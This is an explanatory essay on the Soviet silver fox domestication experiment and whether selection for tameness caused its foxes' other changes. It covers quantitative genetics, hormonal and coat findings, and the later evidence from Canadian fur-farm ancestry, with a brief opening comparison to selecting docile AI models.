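# Side effects of selecting for tameness: what domestication experiments show, and what they suggest about selecting compliant minds

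## What happens to other traits when animals are bred for one?

Selective breeding means choosing parents by some trait so that it becomes more common or more marked in later generations. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, wrote that selection on one character "almost always leads to changes in others", and described the theory of such changes as already well known. Tameness is the most famous case. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for a calm and friendly response to people, and his team later reported changes in hormones, coats, ears and breeding seasons that nobody had selected for. Biologists still argue over how many of those changes the selection caused. A similar question arises when people select for docility in human minds to copy or AI models to train, though these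 may well not respond as foxes do.

Belyaev set out to solve a puzzle raised by Charles Darwin. In *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), Darwin listed domestic animals with drooping ears: cats in China, horses in parts of Russia, sheep in Italy, guinea pigs in Germany, goats and cattle in India, and rabbits, pigs and dogs wherever civilisation was old (reprinted in NPR's *Why Dogs Have Floppy Ears*, 2018). Wolves, by contrast, have upright ears. Farmers have no obvious reason to breed pigs for limp ears, as they do for weight, yet Darwin thought the limpness was "certainly in some manner the result of domestication".

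In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin remarked that every kind of domestic animal has drooping ears in some country. He thought it probable that the ear muscles fall out of use because danger seldom alarms the animals. The later editions on Darwin Online show that he kept this explanation, with small changes of wording, as late as 1872. It assumed that parents pass on the effects of disuse, which later genetics rejected, but it did connect drooping ears to a calm temperament.

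Belyaev made the same connection in a different way. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes how Belyaev, who had read Darwin's book and worked with domestic animals, was puzzled that people had domesticated horses for transport, cattle for food and dogs for protection, yet had ended up with the same floppy ears, curly tails, mottled coats and long breeding seasons. He reasoned that all early keepers needed animals that would not attack people, whatever the animals were for. He therefore proposed that domestication always began with selection for tameness, and that the other shared traits came with it through some genetic connection he could not yet specify. One part of this hypothesis could be true without the other. For example, early keepers may always have favoured calm animals, while the floppy ears had another cause.

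### Tameness, taming and domestication

Tameness here means an animal's inherited tendency to respond to people with little fear or aggression. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* (2026), a mouse-breeding study, distinguishes active tameness, a motivation to approach people, from passive tameness, a reluctance to avoid them. An animal that tolerates being touched may be only passively tame.

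People tame an individual animal by handling and habituating it. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, treat taming as a change within one lifetime that the animal cannot pass on. The standard example is work elephants, whose calves must be tamed in turn. *The Australian dingo* quotes Jared Diamond's point that Hannibal's war elephants and modern Asian work elephants are tamed wild individuals, not members of a genetically distinct population raised in captivity.

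Domestication happens to a population over generations, but researchers disagree about what else defines it. Spengler and colleagues found nine conditions in published definitions, including human benefit, intent and ownership, and kept only two, that the change is heritable and that it occurs in a population. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define it as evolution in response to an environment that people create, and call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside that environment. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objected that this definition would include bed bugs and house sparrows but exclude racehorses and broiler chickens. A simpler definition is enough for a breeding experiment. A scientific opinion on fur animals, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes,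 raccoon dog and chinchilla*, cites one in which animal populations change, genetically and in their observable traits, in response to the selection that comes with living under human supervision.

The domestication syndrome is a proposed set of traits that recur across domesticated animals, such as white patches, floppy ears, shorter jaws and altered breeding seasons. The term comes from crop science. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, trace the idea to 1973, when Jack Harlan and colleagues described an "adaptation syndrome" in cereals. People who sow part of last year's harvest unintentionally favour plants that kept their seed on the stalk until someone gathered it. In 1984, Karl Hammer called this pattern the "domestication syndrome" and suggested that animals might show a parallel. Lord, Larson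 and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, instead attribute the term to botanists of the early 1900s. Spengler and colleagues credit Darwin, probably by mistake, since he described the pattern without using that name.

There is also no settled list of the syndrome's traits. In their 2019 paper, Lord and colleagues compared ten published versions and found no trait common to all of them. Coat colour was the most common, appearing in eight, followed by brain size and jaw length in seven each. Gleeson and Wilson, who think the syndrome is real, agree that no two species show quite the same set. Part of the disagreement is about what "syndrome" means. Gleeson and Wilson use the word for a recurring pattern, whatever its cause. Lord and colleagues use it for a set of traits that become more frequent because of selection on tameness, through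 pleiotropy or linkage (two genetic mechanisms explained below). A pattern could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

### Deliberate and unconscious selection

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value and lose or kill the others without intending to change the breed. For example, a herder who slaughters a bull for goring someone is selecting for docility, whether or not he means to. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, point out that on Darwin's account unconscious selection preserves traits nobody was interested in along with the ones people valued, and that he may have thought it more powerful than methodical selection for that reason.

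Captivity can select for tameness even when nobody tries to tame the animals. Gleeson and Wilson describe an experiment in which King and Donaldson bred wild-caught Norway rats for 25 generations without trying to tame them. Only six of the first twenty females bred, and nearly all of those failed to suckle their young, so the experimenters gave some litters to albino foster mothers. In later generations, every captive-born female was reliably fertile and the rats had lost their fear of people. Hooded, piebald, albino and stub-tailed animals had also appeared. The change in behaviour is easy to explain, because rats too frightened to raise a litter in a cage left few descendants. The coats are less clear evidence of selection than Gleeson and Wilson suggest, because with so few founding mothers, inbreeding alone would reveal hidden colour variants.

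Geneticists separate domestication traits, which arose early and without intent, from improvement traits, which breeders later chose, often in a single breed. The distinction matters for deciding which traits need explaining. If rabbit fanciers bred for lop ears because they liked them, we don't need a link to tameness to explain why some rabbits have them.

### How far does a trait move in one generation?

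Quantitative genetics, the branch of the subject that deals with measurable traits under the influence of many genes, has a short formula for the trait under selection:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. The response, R, is the average of their offspring minus that same population average. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation among animals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is specific to a particular population in a particular setting. If heritability is 0, the offspring of exceptional parents average the same as other offspring, and if it is 1, they average the same as their parents.

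The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example of how differences in fertility can weaken selection. The population averages 30 on a trait with a heritability (h²) of 0.3, and the five chosen parents average 37. The selection differential (S) is therefore 7, and the expected response is h² × S, or 2.1. But the parent who scored 45 left one offspring, while the two who scored 33 and 32 left five each. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers the parents' average to 34.7, S to 4.7 and the expected response to 1.41.

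To compare traits measured in different units, geneticists divide S by the trait's standard deviation. The result is the selection intensity, i, which depends on the fraction of animals the breeder keeps. The response in standard deviations is i · h².

For a trait the breeder ignores, the reasoning takes one more step. Each animal has a breeding value for each trait, which is the part of its genetic make-up for that trait that its young can expect to inherit. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, multiplies the response in the selected trait, X, by the slope that relates breeding values for the ignored trait, Y, to breeding values for X. The terms rearrange into a formula for the correlated response, here in standard deviations of Y per generation:

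CR = i · hX · hY · rG

- i is the selection intensity on X.
- hX and hY are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- rG is the genetic correlation, the degree to which the inherited influences on X and Y are shared, from −1 to 1.

In a hypothetical species, a breeder keeps the tamest 10% of a large population, which gives a selection intensity (i) of 1.755 if tameness scores follow a bell curve. Tameness and ear length both have a heritability (h²) of 0.36, the square root of which is 0.6, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.3. Tameness increases by 1.755 × 0.36, or about 0.63 standard deviations, per generation. Ear length increases by 1.755 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.19 standard deviations, even though the breeder selects only for tameness. If the genetic correlation were zero, ear length would not change, and if it were negative, ears would get shorter.

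Some of these traits are mostly either present or absent. Geneticists often treat such a trait as appearing when an animal passes a threshold on a hidden continuous scale. Suppose 1% of animals initially have white patches. If the population then shifted 0.19 standard deviations toward the threshold, about 1.6% would have them, an increase a breeder could easily miss for a generation or two.

Checking whether calmer animals have longer ears measures the phenotypic correlation, the degree to which the traits go together in individuals for whatever reason. This can be a badly misleading estimate of the genetic correlation, rG. Suppose good feeding makes cubs both calmer and bigger. The calmest parents will then be bigger than average, but if size and calmness share no genes, their cubs will not be. In Walsh's example, the selected parents exceed the average by 5 on a second trait whose heritability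 is 0.3. The change in their offspring could be positive, negative or zero depending on rG, so multiplying 0.3 by 5 to predict a change of 1.5 is wrong. The two correlations often have the same sign and a similar size, so the phenotypic one is better than nothing. The proper estimate uses relatives, comparing parents' tameness with their offspring's ear length and parents' ear length with their offspring's tameness.

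The formulas describe a single generation starting from an unselected population, so the totals they suggest for ten generations of the illustrative programme, 6.3 standard deviations of tameness and 1.9 of ear length, are unreliable. Selection changes the quantities that go into the formulas. Even one round changes the genetic variance, because parents chosen for the same trait resemble one another more than animals picked at random. Over more rounds the favoured gene variants become common, and once a variant is universal it contributes no variation for selection to use. The genetic correlation can also drift or shrink. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, warns that once gene frequencies have changed appreciably, the starting variances "essentially lack any predictive power" for the long run.

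### Why an unselected trait might change

A line bred for tameness could end up with floppier ears for at least five reasons, and testing each one requires different evidence.

Pleiotropy is when one gene affects several traits. If a variant that calms a fox also softens its ear cartilage, selecting for calmness will also select for soft ears while that variant spreads. The same effect should appear in independent lines that carry the variant, and breeding foxes only for floppy ears should make them somewhat tamer. The most direct test is to alter the gene and see whether both traits change.

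Linkage can for a while look like pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. In linkage, two different genes, such as one affecting temperament and another affecting ears, lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. Each generation, the shuffling of chromosomes in eggs and sperm separates some of these pairs, so the association fades. To distinguish linkage from pleiotropy, researchers can cross two lines, keep interbreeding the descendants, and check whether the traits are still inherited together. If shuffling separates two genes in 1% of eggs and sperm, their association takes about 69 generations to halve, and foxes breed only once a year. An intercross that runs for a few generations can therefore rule out loose linkage but often can't distinguish very close linkage from pleiotropy.

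Genetic drift can change other traits even if they have no connection to the selected one. In a small breeding population, gene variants pass to the next generation partly by chance, and a rare coat pattern can become common because two or three foxes that carried it happened to leave many cubs. The best check is to breed several tame lines from the same stock. Under drift, ears should become floppier in some lines and less floppy in others, while under pleiotropy they should change in the same direction in every line. Unselected lines of the same size show how much change to expect from drift alone. Lord and colleagues (2019) also ask whether the tamer individuals within a line are the ones with the unusual trait. This is a sensible test, but it can mislead, because one very tame father with a white chest can cause whiteness and tameness to occur together by chance in his descendants for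 several generations.

Unnoticed direct selection is the awkward one for any experimenter, because it means the trait was under selection after all. Perhaps the staff had a soft spot for cubs with white faces, or cage life favoured females that bred early, as it seems to have done in King and Donaldson's rats. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the two-trait version of the breeder's equation, which separates this from a correlated response:

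RY = GXY · βX + GYY · βY

The β terms measure direct selection on each trait with the other held constant. GXY is the genetic covariance of the two traits, which is their genetic correlation before standardising, and GYY is the heritable variance in Y. The first product is the correlated response. The second is the effect of selection on Y itself, which can change Y even when the traits share no genes. Estimating this second effect requires records of every animal's traits and number of offspring, to test whether white-faced foxes left more offspring than other equally tame foxes. A comparison line kept in the same cages but not selected for tameness should also undergo any change the cages cause. It would not reveal the effect of a breeder's preference for white faces unless the breeder favoured them in both lines.

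Finally, the ignored trait may change as a consequence of the selected one. Stress impairs reproduction in captive mammals; Gleeson and Wilson list fewer offspring, lower birth weights and poorer survival of the young. So females might breed earlier simply because they are calmer. Statistically, this is a genetic correlation, since any gene for calm is then indirectly a gene for early breeding, and some geneticists would call it pleiotropy. But in this case an experimenter can make ordinary foxes calmer without changing their genes, by early handling or quieter housing, and see whether they too breed earlier. The same experiment would test Darwin's similar explanation of drooping ears. If he was right, a hand-reared fox with no threats to listen for should grow up with weaker ear muscles and limper ears, whatever its parents were like.

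## How was the fox experiment run, and what changed besides tameness?

To find out whether selecting for tameness changes other traits too, Belyaev had to breed foxes for decades in a country where genetics was politically dangerous. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin, had turned the Soviet state against genetics. Geneticists lost their jobs, went to prison or died. Belyaev's brother was among the dead, according to *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward* in Science News. Belyaev himself lost his post as head of a fur-breeding department in Moscow in 1948. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), he spent the 1950s doing genetics under the guise of animal physiology, then moved to Novosibirsk in Siberia, where the new Institute of Cytology and Genetics housed the experiment. Lyudmila Trut joined him there at 25 and was still leading the work at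 85.

The project nearly ended in its first year. Dugatkin recounts that Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev visited in September 1959 intending to close the institute, but his daughter Rada, a journalist trained as a biologist, talked him out of it. Khrushchev dismissed the director instead, and Belyaev took over.

### Founders, test and scores

Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Fur farmers had bred the foxes' ancestors in cages for about half a century, first in Canada, and Trut writes that the founders were already tamer than their wild relatives. *Human Social Evolution* reports that most farm foxes of the time still reacted to a gloved hand with aggression, fear or both, but a few were calmer and more inclined to explore it. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* describes the 130 founders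 as the foxes that avoided people least, so choosing them was itself a round of selection.

The test begins when a cub is a month old. An experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the cub is loose with others and can approach either the person or another cub. The experimenter repeats this every month until the cub is six or seven months old. At seven or eight months, around sexual maturity, the fox gets its final class:

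- Class III foxes flee from the experimenter, or bite when the experimenter strokes or handles them.
- Class II foxes let people pet and handle them but show no friendly response.
- Class I foxes wag their tails and whine at people.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", seek people out. They whimper for attention, and sniff and lick the experimenter.

Trut's team added Class IE only in the sixth generation, when the original scale no longer separated the best foxes from the merely friendly ones. At first the breeders selected for passive tameness, favouring foxes that did not flee or bite. Once foxes scored higher for whimpering and licking, the breeders were selecting for active tameness, and a fox that tolerated handling with indifference would no longer have been a good choice for breeding.

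Researchers at the institute now also use a numerical version of the glove test. In *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes* (Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues, 2026), the tame foxes scored between +4 and +4.5, unselected foxes between −0.75 and +1, and foxes bred for aggression between −3.5 and −2.5.

The team limited human contact to make sure they were selecting for inherited tameness rather than the effects of upbringing. Nobody trained the foxes, and most lived in cages with only brief, rationed visits from people. Cubs stayed with their mothers for six to eight weeks, then with their littermates until they were three months old, and after that each had its own cage.

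### How many foxes bred

Sources give different figures for the share of foxes that became parents, but the figures imply selection of similar strength. Dugatkin and *Human Social Evolution* both put the share at about the tamest 10% in each generation. Trut writes that in recent years no more than 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females had bred. With equal numbers of each sex, 5% of males and 20% of females is 12.5% of all foxes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the selection intensity is about 2.06 for males and 1.40 for females, which averages 1.73, compared with 1.755 for a flat 10%.

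The difference between the sexes matters more for drift, because a small number of fathers passes on half the genes of the next generation. Trut's team brought in foxes from commercial farms to limit inbreeding. She reports inbreeding coefficients between 0.02 and 0.07, meaning a cub had a 2 to 7% chance of having inherited two copies of the same ancestral gene.

### The comparison lines

The institute also kept an unselected line, bred from ordinary farm stock without deliberate selection for behaviour, and an aggressive line, bred from the foxes that reacted worst to people. According to the University of Illinois history, farms tend to select for tameness by accident because the fiercest animals are hard to handle, so Belyaev's team bred the aggressive line to preserve the original behaviour.

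The aggressive line has also been selected for decades, so it doesn't represent foxes as they were in 1959. If tame foxes have less of some hormone than aggressive ones, the level may have fallen in the tame line, risen in the aggressive line, or both. Only a comparison with unselected foxes can show which happened, and several well-known studies left them out.

### How fast the foxes became tame

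The first elite foxes appeared in the sixth generation, after about six years. The share of cubs that were elite was 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes. Elite cubs whimper and lick before they are a month old. Trut reports that several tame foxes escaped from the farm over the years, stayed away for days, and all came back.

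This is fast for evolution but not for selective breeding. Trut's team estimated that about 35% of the variation in how farm foxes defended themselves against an experimenter was genetic. If that figure is a heritability (h²) in the breeder's sense, a selection intensity of 1.73 should move the average by about 0.6 standard deviations in one generation. After six generations at that rate, the average fox would be as tame as the tamest one in several thousand at the start, without any new mutations.

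Later progress was much slower. If a fox counts as elite when it passes a threshold on a bell-shaped scale, the share of elite foxes rises from 18% to 35% when the average shifts by only about half a standard deviation, and that took ten generations. Selection may have used up much of the easily selected variation by then, and the foxes brought in from commercial farms would have lowered the average tameness.

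The breeding herd fell from 700 in 1996 to 100 in 1998 because the institute could not pay for food or salaries. The line survived, and Trut reports in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that it had reached its 58th generation by early 2017. The foxes researchers have measured since 1998 descend from that reduced herd, and a cut this large could have caused substantial genetic drift.

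### Is the difference inherited?

The team swapped newborn cubs between tame and aggressive mothers to test whether tame mothers make their cubs tame by example or by staying calm around keepers. Simpson (2020), in *Fear and Foxes*, reports that the cubs grew up to behave like their genetic parents rather than the mothers that reared them.

Swapping cubs at birth doesn't rule out influences in the womb, where a frightened vixen's stress hormones could reach her cubs. The researchers therefore transplanted embryos between mothers that reacted differently to people, and according to the University of Illinois history, the results also pointed to a genetic basis. Between 2001 and 2004, researchers crossed tame foxes with aggressive ones and mated the offspring back to tame foxes. Tame behaviour separated out again among the grandchildren, as expected if the parent lines differed in their genes.

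Simpson's conclusion that tameness is "highly heritable" is compatible with Trut's 35%, because they concern different comparisons. The 35% is the genetic share of the differences among individual farm foxes, which also had other causes. Cross-fostering tests the difference between two lines after years of selection, and that difference can be almost entirely genetic even when heritability within either line is modest.

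### Tameness is not obedience

The test measures how a fox responds when a person approaches and tries to touch it. The fox is given no command or task, and it isn't rewarded for restraint. According to Science News, Trut has said that the foxes still don't follow commands as dogs do, although they wag their tails and roll over to have their bellies rubbed. She said the few that people had raised at home were as devoted as dogs "but as independent as cats".

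This shows that decades of strong selection for friendliness to people did not produce obedience as a by-product. Tame foxes may still be able to learn commands. Nearly all the foxes in the experiment grew up in cages without training, and Trut thought that cubs raised and trained like puppies might turn out very differently. Trut also called the foxes "eager to please", but the test did not measure that. A fox that whimpers for attention wants contact, and may have no interest in what the person wants.

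Selecting against aggression towards people evidently did not eliminate aggression towards other foxes. When the experimenters tested tame cubs in groups, the cubs snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler.

### Stress hormones and serotonin

The clearest change that the breeders did not select for is in the stress axis, the chain of glands that releases cortisol. The hypothalamus, a region of the brain, signals the pituitary gland to release a hormone called ACTH, which prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Trut reports that after 12 generations, the foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, the group of hormones that includes cortisol, was slightly more than half that of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, it had halved again. The tame foxes' adrenal glands also reacted less sharply to emotional stress, and Dugatkin adds that the glands shrank over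 the generations.

Gulevich and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. They shut eight females from each of the tame, unselected and aggressive lines in an animal carrier for ten minutes and measured cortisol beforehand, immediately afterwards and two hours later. The tame foxes had the lowest cortisol at every measurement, and it did not rise after confinement. In the other two lines it rose significantly, then fell within two hours. The comparison with the unselected line shows that tame foxes differ from ordinary farm foxes, not just from unusually aggressive ones.

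The experiment doesn't show whether tame foxes respond less to stress in general or simply find people less stressful. A person has to catch the fox, put it in the carrier and draw its blood, and the tame line has been bred for sixty years to tolerate such contact with people. A stressor that doesn't involve people, such as a sudden noise at night, would better test the stress axis as a whole.

Gulevich's team also measured blood sugar, which cortisol and noradrenaline both help to raise. After an overnight fast, tame foxes of both sexes had lower blood glucose than unselected or aggressive foxes. When the researchers injected glucose, the three lines cleared it at similar rates overall, so the difference probably comes from how much sugar stress hormones release into the blood. Across all the foxes together, friendlier animals had lower glucose, but this adds little evidence, because pooling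 lines that differ in average friendliness and average glucose produces a correlation even if the two are unrelated within each line.

Trut reports that the brains of tame foxes had more serotonin than those of controls, along with more of its main breakdown product and more of the enzyme that limits how fast the brain makes it. Since all three rose, the tame foxes were probably making more serotonin and not just clearing it more slowly. Serotonin tends to inhibit aggression in animals, so the increase is unsurprising in foxes bred not to bite. Dugatkin writes that the increase produced "happier" animals, although no one had measured their happiness.

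### What the pituitary study found

Tame foxes have less of the hormone ACTH in their blood than aggressive ones. To find out why, Hekman, Johnson and colleagues (2018, *Anterior Pituitary Transcriptome Suggests Differences in ACTH Release in Tame and Aggressive Foxes*) measured gene activity in the front part of the pituitary, which makes ACTH, in six tame and six aggressive foxes. They extracted messenger RNA, the working copies that cells make of active genes, and counted the copies from each gene.

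POMC, the obvious candidate, is the gene for the large protein that cells cut up to make ACTH. It was the most active gene in the gland, but it was equally active in both lines. Of the nearly 19,000 genes active in the gland, 346 differed in activity between the lines, with 191 more active in aggressive foxes and 155 in tame ones. The team rechecked nine genes by another method and confirmed eight. Simpson explains that the 346 included more genes than expected for exocytosis, the process by which a cell releases stored hormones.

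In a University of Illinois news release, Hekman suggested that tame foxes may make as much of the hormone as aggressive ones but release it into the bloodstream less efficiently. This is a reasonable guess, but the data cannot confirm it. Gene activity responds to experience, so the genes involved in release might well be less active because a calm fox's gland receives fewer alarm signals. The study also had no unselected foxes, so it cannot show which line changed. A later study of the hypothalamus, which signals the gland, found different candidate genes.

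### A longer window for making friends

Young dogs and foxes form social bonds most easily during a limited period. It begins when the animal can sense and explore its surroundings, and ends when unfamiliar things start to frighten it. Trut reports that ordinary farm fox cubs start responding to sounds on day 16 and show fear at about six weeks. Tame cubs respond to sounds two days earlier, open their eyes a day earlier, and do not show fear until nine weeks or later. Counting from the first response to sound, the period lasts at least 49 days in tame cubs, compared with about 26 in ordinary ones. Dogs first show fear at 8 to 12 weeks, depending on the breed.

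Corticosteroid levels in fox cubs follow a similar timetable, rising steeply between two and four months of age and reaching adult levels by eight months. In one of the institute's studies, both the fear and the hormone surge appeared later as selection progressed.

Even with limited handling, experience may influence how tame a fox becomes, along with its genes. Every cub meets a person with food at one month old and again at two months. Ordinary cubs already show fear by the second meeting, while tame cubs probably do not. The visits may therefore have a larger effect on tame cubs, in which case the breeders were partly selecting for a readiness to learn that people are harmless.

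### Breeding earlier and for longer

Wild foxes mature at about eight months and mate once a year, between late January and late March in Siberia. Fur farmers had tried for decades to get a second litter each year and failed. Trut reports that tame foxes mature about a month earlier and have, on average, one more cub per litter than the normal four or five. Lord and colleagues, relying on a 1975 report by Belyaev and Trut, write that fecundity did not increase. Trut's figure is more than twenty years newer than that report, so both could be right if fecundity increased after 1975. Larger litters also put more cubs into each year's test, which could have given fertile families an advantage unrelated to temperament.

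The mating season also lengthened in some selected foxes, 16% of them according to Lord's team. Most of these probably mated only slightly outside the usual dates, because Trut writes that very few vixens mated in November and December or in April and May, and that only a few of those mated twice in a year. In forty years, no cub from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood. Belyaev and Trut had expected selection to produce foxes that bred all year round, as dogs do, and Trut listed the absence of such foxes among the remaining puzzles.

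### Coats, tails and ears

Visible changes began between the eighth and tenth generations. Patches of coat without pigment came first, including a white star on the face, and then floppy ears and curled tails. The first fox with floppy ears, Mechta ("Dream"), appeared in 1969. Shorter legs and tails, underbites and overbites followed after 15 to 20 generations. Trut's team also reported differences in the skull.

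Lord and colleagues give these frequencies for the two lines:

| Trait | Selected line | Unselected line |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Delayed ear raising | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Trut's own description broadly agrees. She calls the new traits "still fairly rare" and says that most occur in between a few foxes per hundred and a few per ten thousand. She also writes that some of them are at least ten times less common in commercial foxes. That is roughly true of white patches and curled tails, but mottling was only five times as common in the selected line, and delayed ear raising only about a third more common.

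Floppy ears are the trait people remember, so the evidence for them deserves the most caution. All fox cubs are born with floppy ears, and "delayed ear raising" means that the ears were still down after three weeks. Many of these cubs presumably grew up with upright ears. The trait appeared in 23 of every 10,000 selected foxes, compared with 17 of every 10,000 unselected ones. Lord's team notes that nobody reported whether the difference was statistically significant. A researcher would need about 87,000 foxes in each line to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, and the whole experiment had bred about 45,000 in forty years. Floppy-eared foxes do exist, but they are very rare, and selection for tameness may not have made them any more common.

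Some of the confusion comes from reporting percentage increases without the starting rates. A blog post, *In Clever as a Fox, Geoffrey Milburn asks*, lists a 35% increase in floppy ears and a 6,900% increase in short tails. The ear figure matches a rise from 0.17% to 0.23%, or six more foxes in 10,000. The scholarly paper *Evolution of the sheep coat* can also mislead. It states that more than half of the foxes showed the physical and hormonal traits after 50 years. Even if no fox had more than one of the four traits in the table, fewer than 22% would have had any of them. The paper's figure may refer to the share of foxes in the elite class, which was above half, or it may include the hormonal changes.

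White patches appeared in 12% of the tame foxes and 1% of the comparison foxes. Curled tails appeared in 9% and 1%, respectively. These differences are too large to be explained by small sample sizes. Even so, most tame foxes had neither trait.

### Belyaev's explanation: destabilising selection

In *Destabilizing selection as a factor in domestication*, Belyaev (1979) called his explanation for these changes "destabilizing selection". Natural selection usually keeps development stable by favouring animals that develop normally. Belyaev thought that selecting for a new kind of behaviour could make development less stable.

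According to Trut, an animal's friendliness or hostility depends on its balance of hormones and neurotransmitters, and the genes that control this balance also help regulate development before and after birth. On this account, breeding for tameness favours variants of these genes that shift the timing of development, which also changes traits that seem unrelated to temperament. Mammals share most of these mechanisms, so selecting for tameness should have similar side effects in foxes, dogs and pigs. In modern genetic terms, this is a claim about pleiotropy, in which one gene affects many traits, here through hormones and the timing of development.

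Trut cites several changes in timing as support. Tame cubs begin to hear earlier and become fearful later. Floppy ears are normal in newborn cubs, so an adult with them has kept an infant trait. In foxes with the white star, the cells that will become pigment cells start migrating about two days late in the embryo, and some may die before they reach the skin.

She also compares Belyaev's idea with a simpler one, that strong selection on any trait that depends on many genes can upset an animal's development and bring out abnormalities. If that were the explanation, she argues, the abnormalities should depend on which mutations the founders happened to carry, so foxes from another stock would show different ones, and pigs or cattle would differ even more. Instead, domestic animals resemble one another. Her argument depends on how strong the resemblance is, and Lord and colleagues, who found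 no trait common to all ten published lists of the syndrome, would call the resemblance weak.

A more serious problem is that the theory does not specify whether each developmental change should come earlier or later. Hearing and puberty come earlier in tame foxes, while fear comes later, and Trut counts all of these as support. The theory could also have explained later hearing and no change in puberty. It would be easier to test if it specified the regulatory genes or predicted in advance which stages would come earlier and which later.

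Trut also writes that the stresses of captivity trigger the new traits. Captivity alone cannot be enough, because the unselected foxes also lived in cages. They had more cortisol in their blood than the selected foxes, but only about a twelfth as many of them had white patches.

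## Did selection for tameness cause the foxes' other changes?

The white patches could have a cause other than selection for tameness, even with captivity ruled out as the sole cause. In 2015 Raymond Coppinger, a biologist who studied the evolution of dogs, saw old photographs of spotted farm foxes at a fox museum on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. According to The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019), they looked just like Belyaev's foxes. Kathryn Lord, an animal behaviourist whom Coppinger had mentored, later traced the Russian foxes' ancestry with him and two other researchers. They concluded that most of the traits credited to selection for tameness existed before the experiment, so the experiment could not show that selection had caused them.

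### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

The first people who tried to farm foxes found that most would not breed in captivity, and that females often ate their young. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton succeeded on Prince Edward Island by giving the animals large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. Lord's team writes that the two men had a breeding pair by 1883 and started a farm with two pairs in 1887. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) dates the first record of captive-bred red foxes to 1896. By either account, farmers had bred foxes for more than sixty years before Belyaev began his experiment. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the Canadian industry, supplied 65 pairs to start fur farms in Russia.

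Genetic evidence supports this history. Rando's team, which included Trut, compiled mitochondrial DNA from 369 foxes in ten farm populations across North America and Eurasia. All 15 variants they found are native to North America. Most fit an eastern Canadian origin, and a few are typical of Alaska and the west. Foxes inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, so the results don't rule out some local male ancestors, but the Canadian ancestry is no longer in serious dispute.

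How tame the Canadian foxes were is much less certain. Lord and colleagues call them unusually friendly and reproduce a 1922 photograph of Frank holding one in his arms. The New York Times cites a 1921 trade magazine story that Frank took two foxes to a dance in Montreal, where girls danced with the animals around their necks. Anna Kukekova, a geneticist who works with Trut, replied that old photographs are not scientific evidence and that nothing shows that the Canadian foxes sought people out as Belyaev's did.

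She has a point, because a fox that tolerates a dance may simply have been handled a lot. We can't tell from the photographs whether a fox was tamed or inherited a tendency to be tame, and promoters presumably showed off their calmest foxes. Most farm foxes of the 1950s still reacted to a gloved hand with fear or aggression. Even so, breeding in captivity must have favoured calmer foxes to some degree, as it did with King and Donaldson's rats. Wild animals can be hard to breed in captivity, and Belyaev gave up a similar experiment with river otters because so few of them bred.

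### Three tests for a side effect

Lord and colleagues propose three tests for whether a trait is a side effect of selection for tameness. It should appear, or at least rise rapidly, when the selection starts. It should be significantly more common in the selected population. And within that population, the tamer animals should be the likelier ones to have it. They found no fox trait that met all three:

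| Trait | Known before the experiment? | More common in the selected line? | Linked to tameness in individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | Yes | Yes, 12 times | No data |
| Curled tail | Unknown | Yes, 9 times | No data |
| Brown mottling | Yes | 5 times, but rare | No data |
| Floppy ears | Yes | Barely | No data |
| Longer breeding season | Yes | Yes, in 16% of foxes | No data |
| Earlier maturity | No | Yes, by a month | No data |
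| Skull shape | Unknown | Too little to tell the lines apart | No data |

The evidence on timing is strongest for coats. Prince Edward Island farmers deliberately bred foxes with white markings, and they noticed that crossing two such foxes sometimes produced young that held their heads askew. Belyaev later described the same head tilt in his own foxes, which suggests that the two populations shared the genes responsible. A photograph of an adult Canadian fox shows white spotting and one floppy ear. One island farm recorded breeding from 12 March to 4 June in 1913, and a 1922 report described a vixen that bred again in the same season after losing her litter. These breeding dates are hard to compare with the Russian farm's, because those farms housed mated pairs together while the Russian farm kept the sexes apart.

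The archaeologist Melinda Zeder objected to this use of the Canadian foxes. Gleeson and Wilson's *Straw Foxes* (2020) summarises her argument that finding syndrome traits in the founders cannot logically count against the syndrome. If the farms had already made the foxes somewhat tamer, Belyaev's hypothesis would predict a few white patches and floppy ears.

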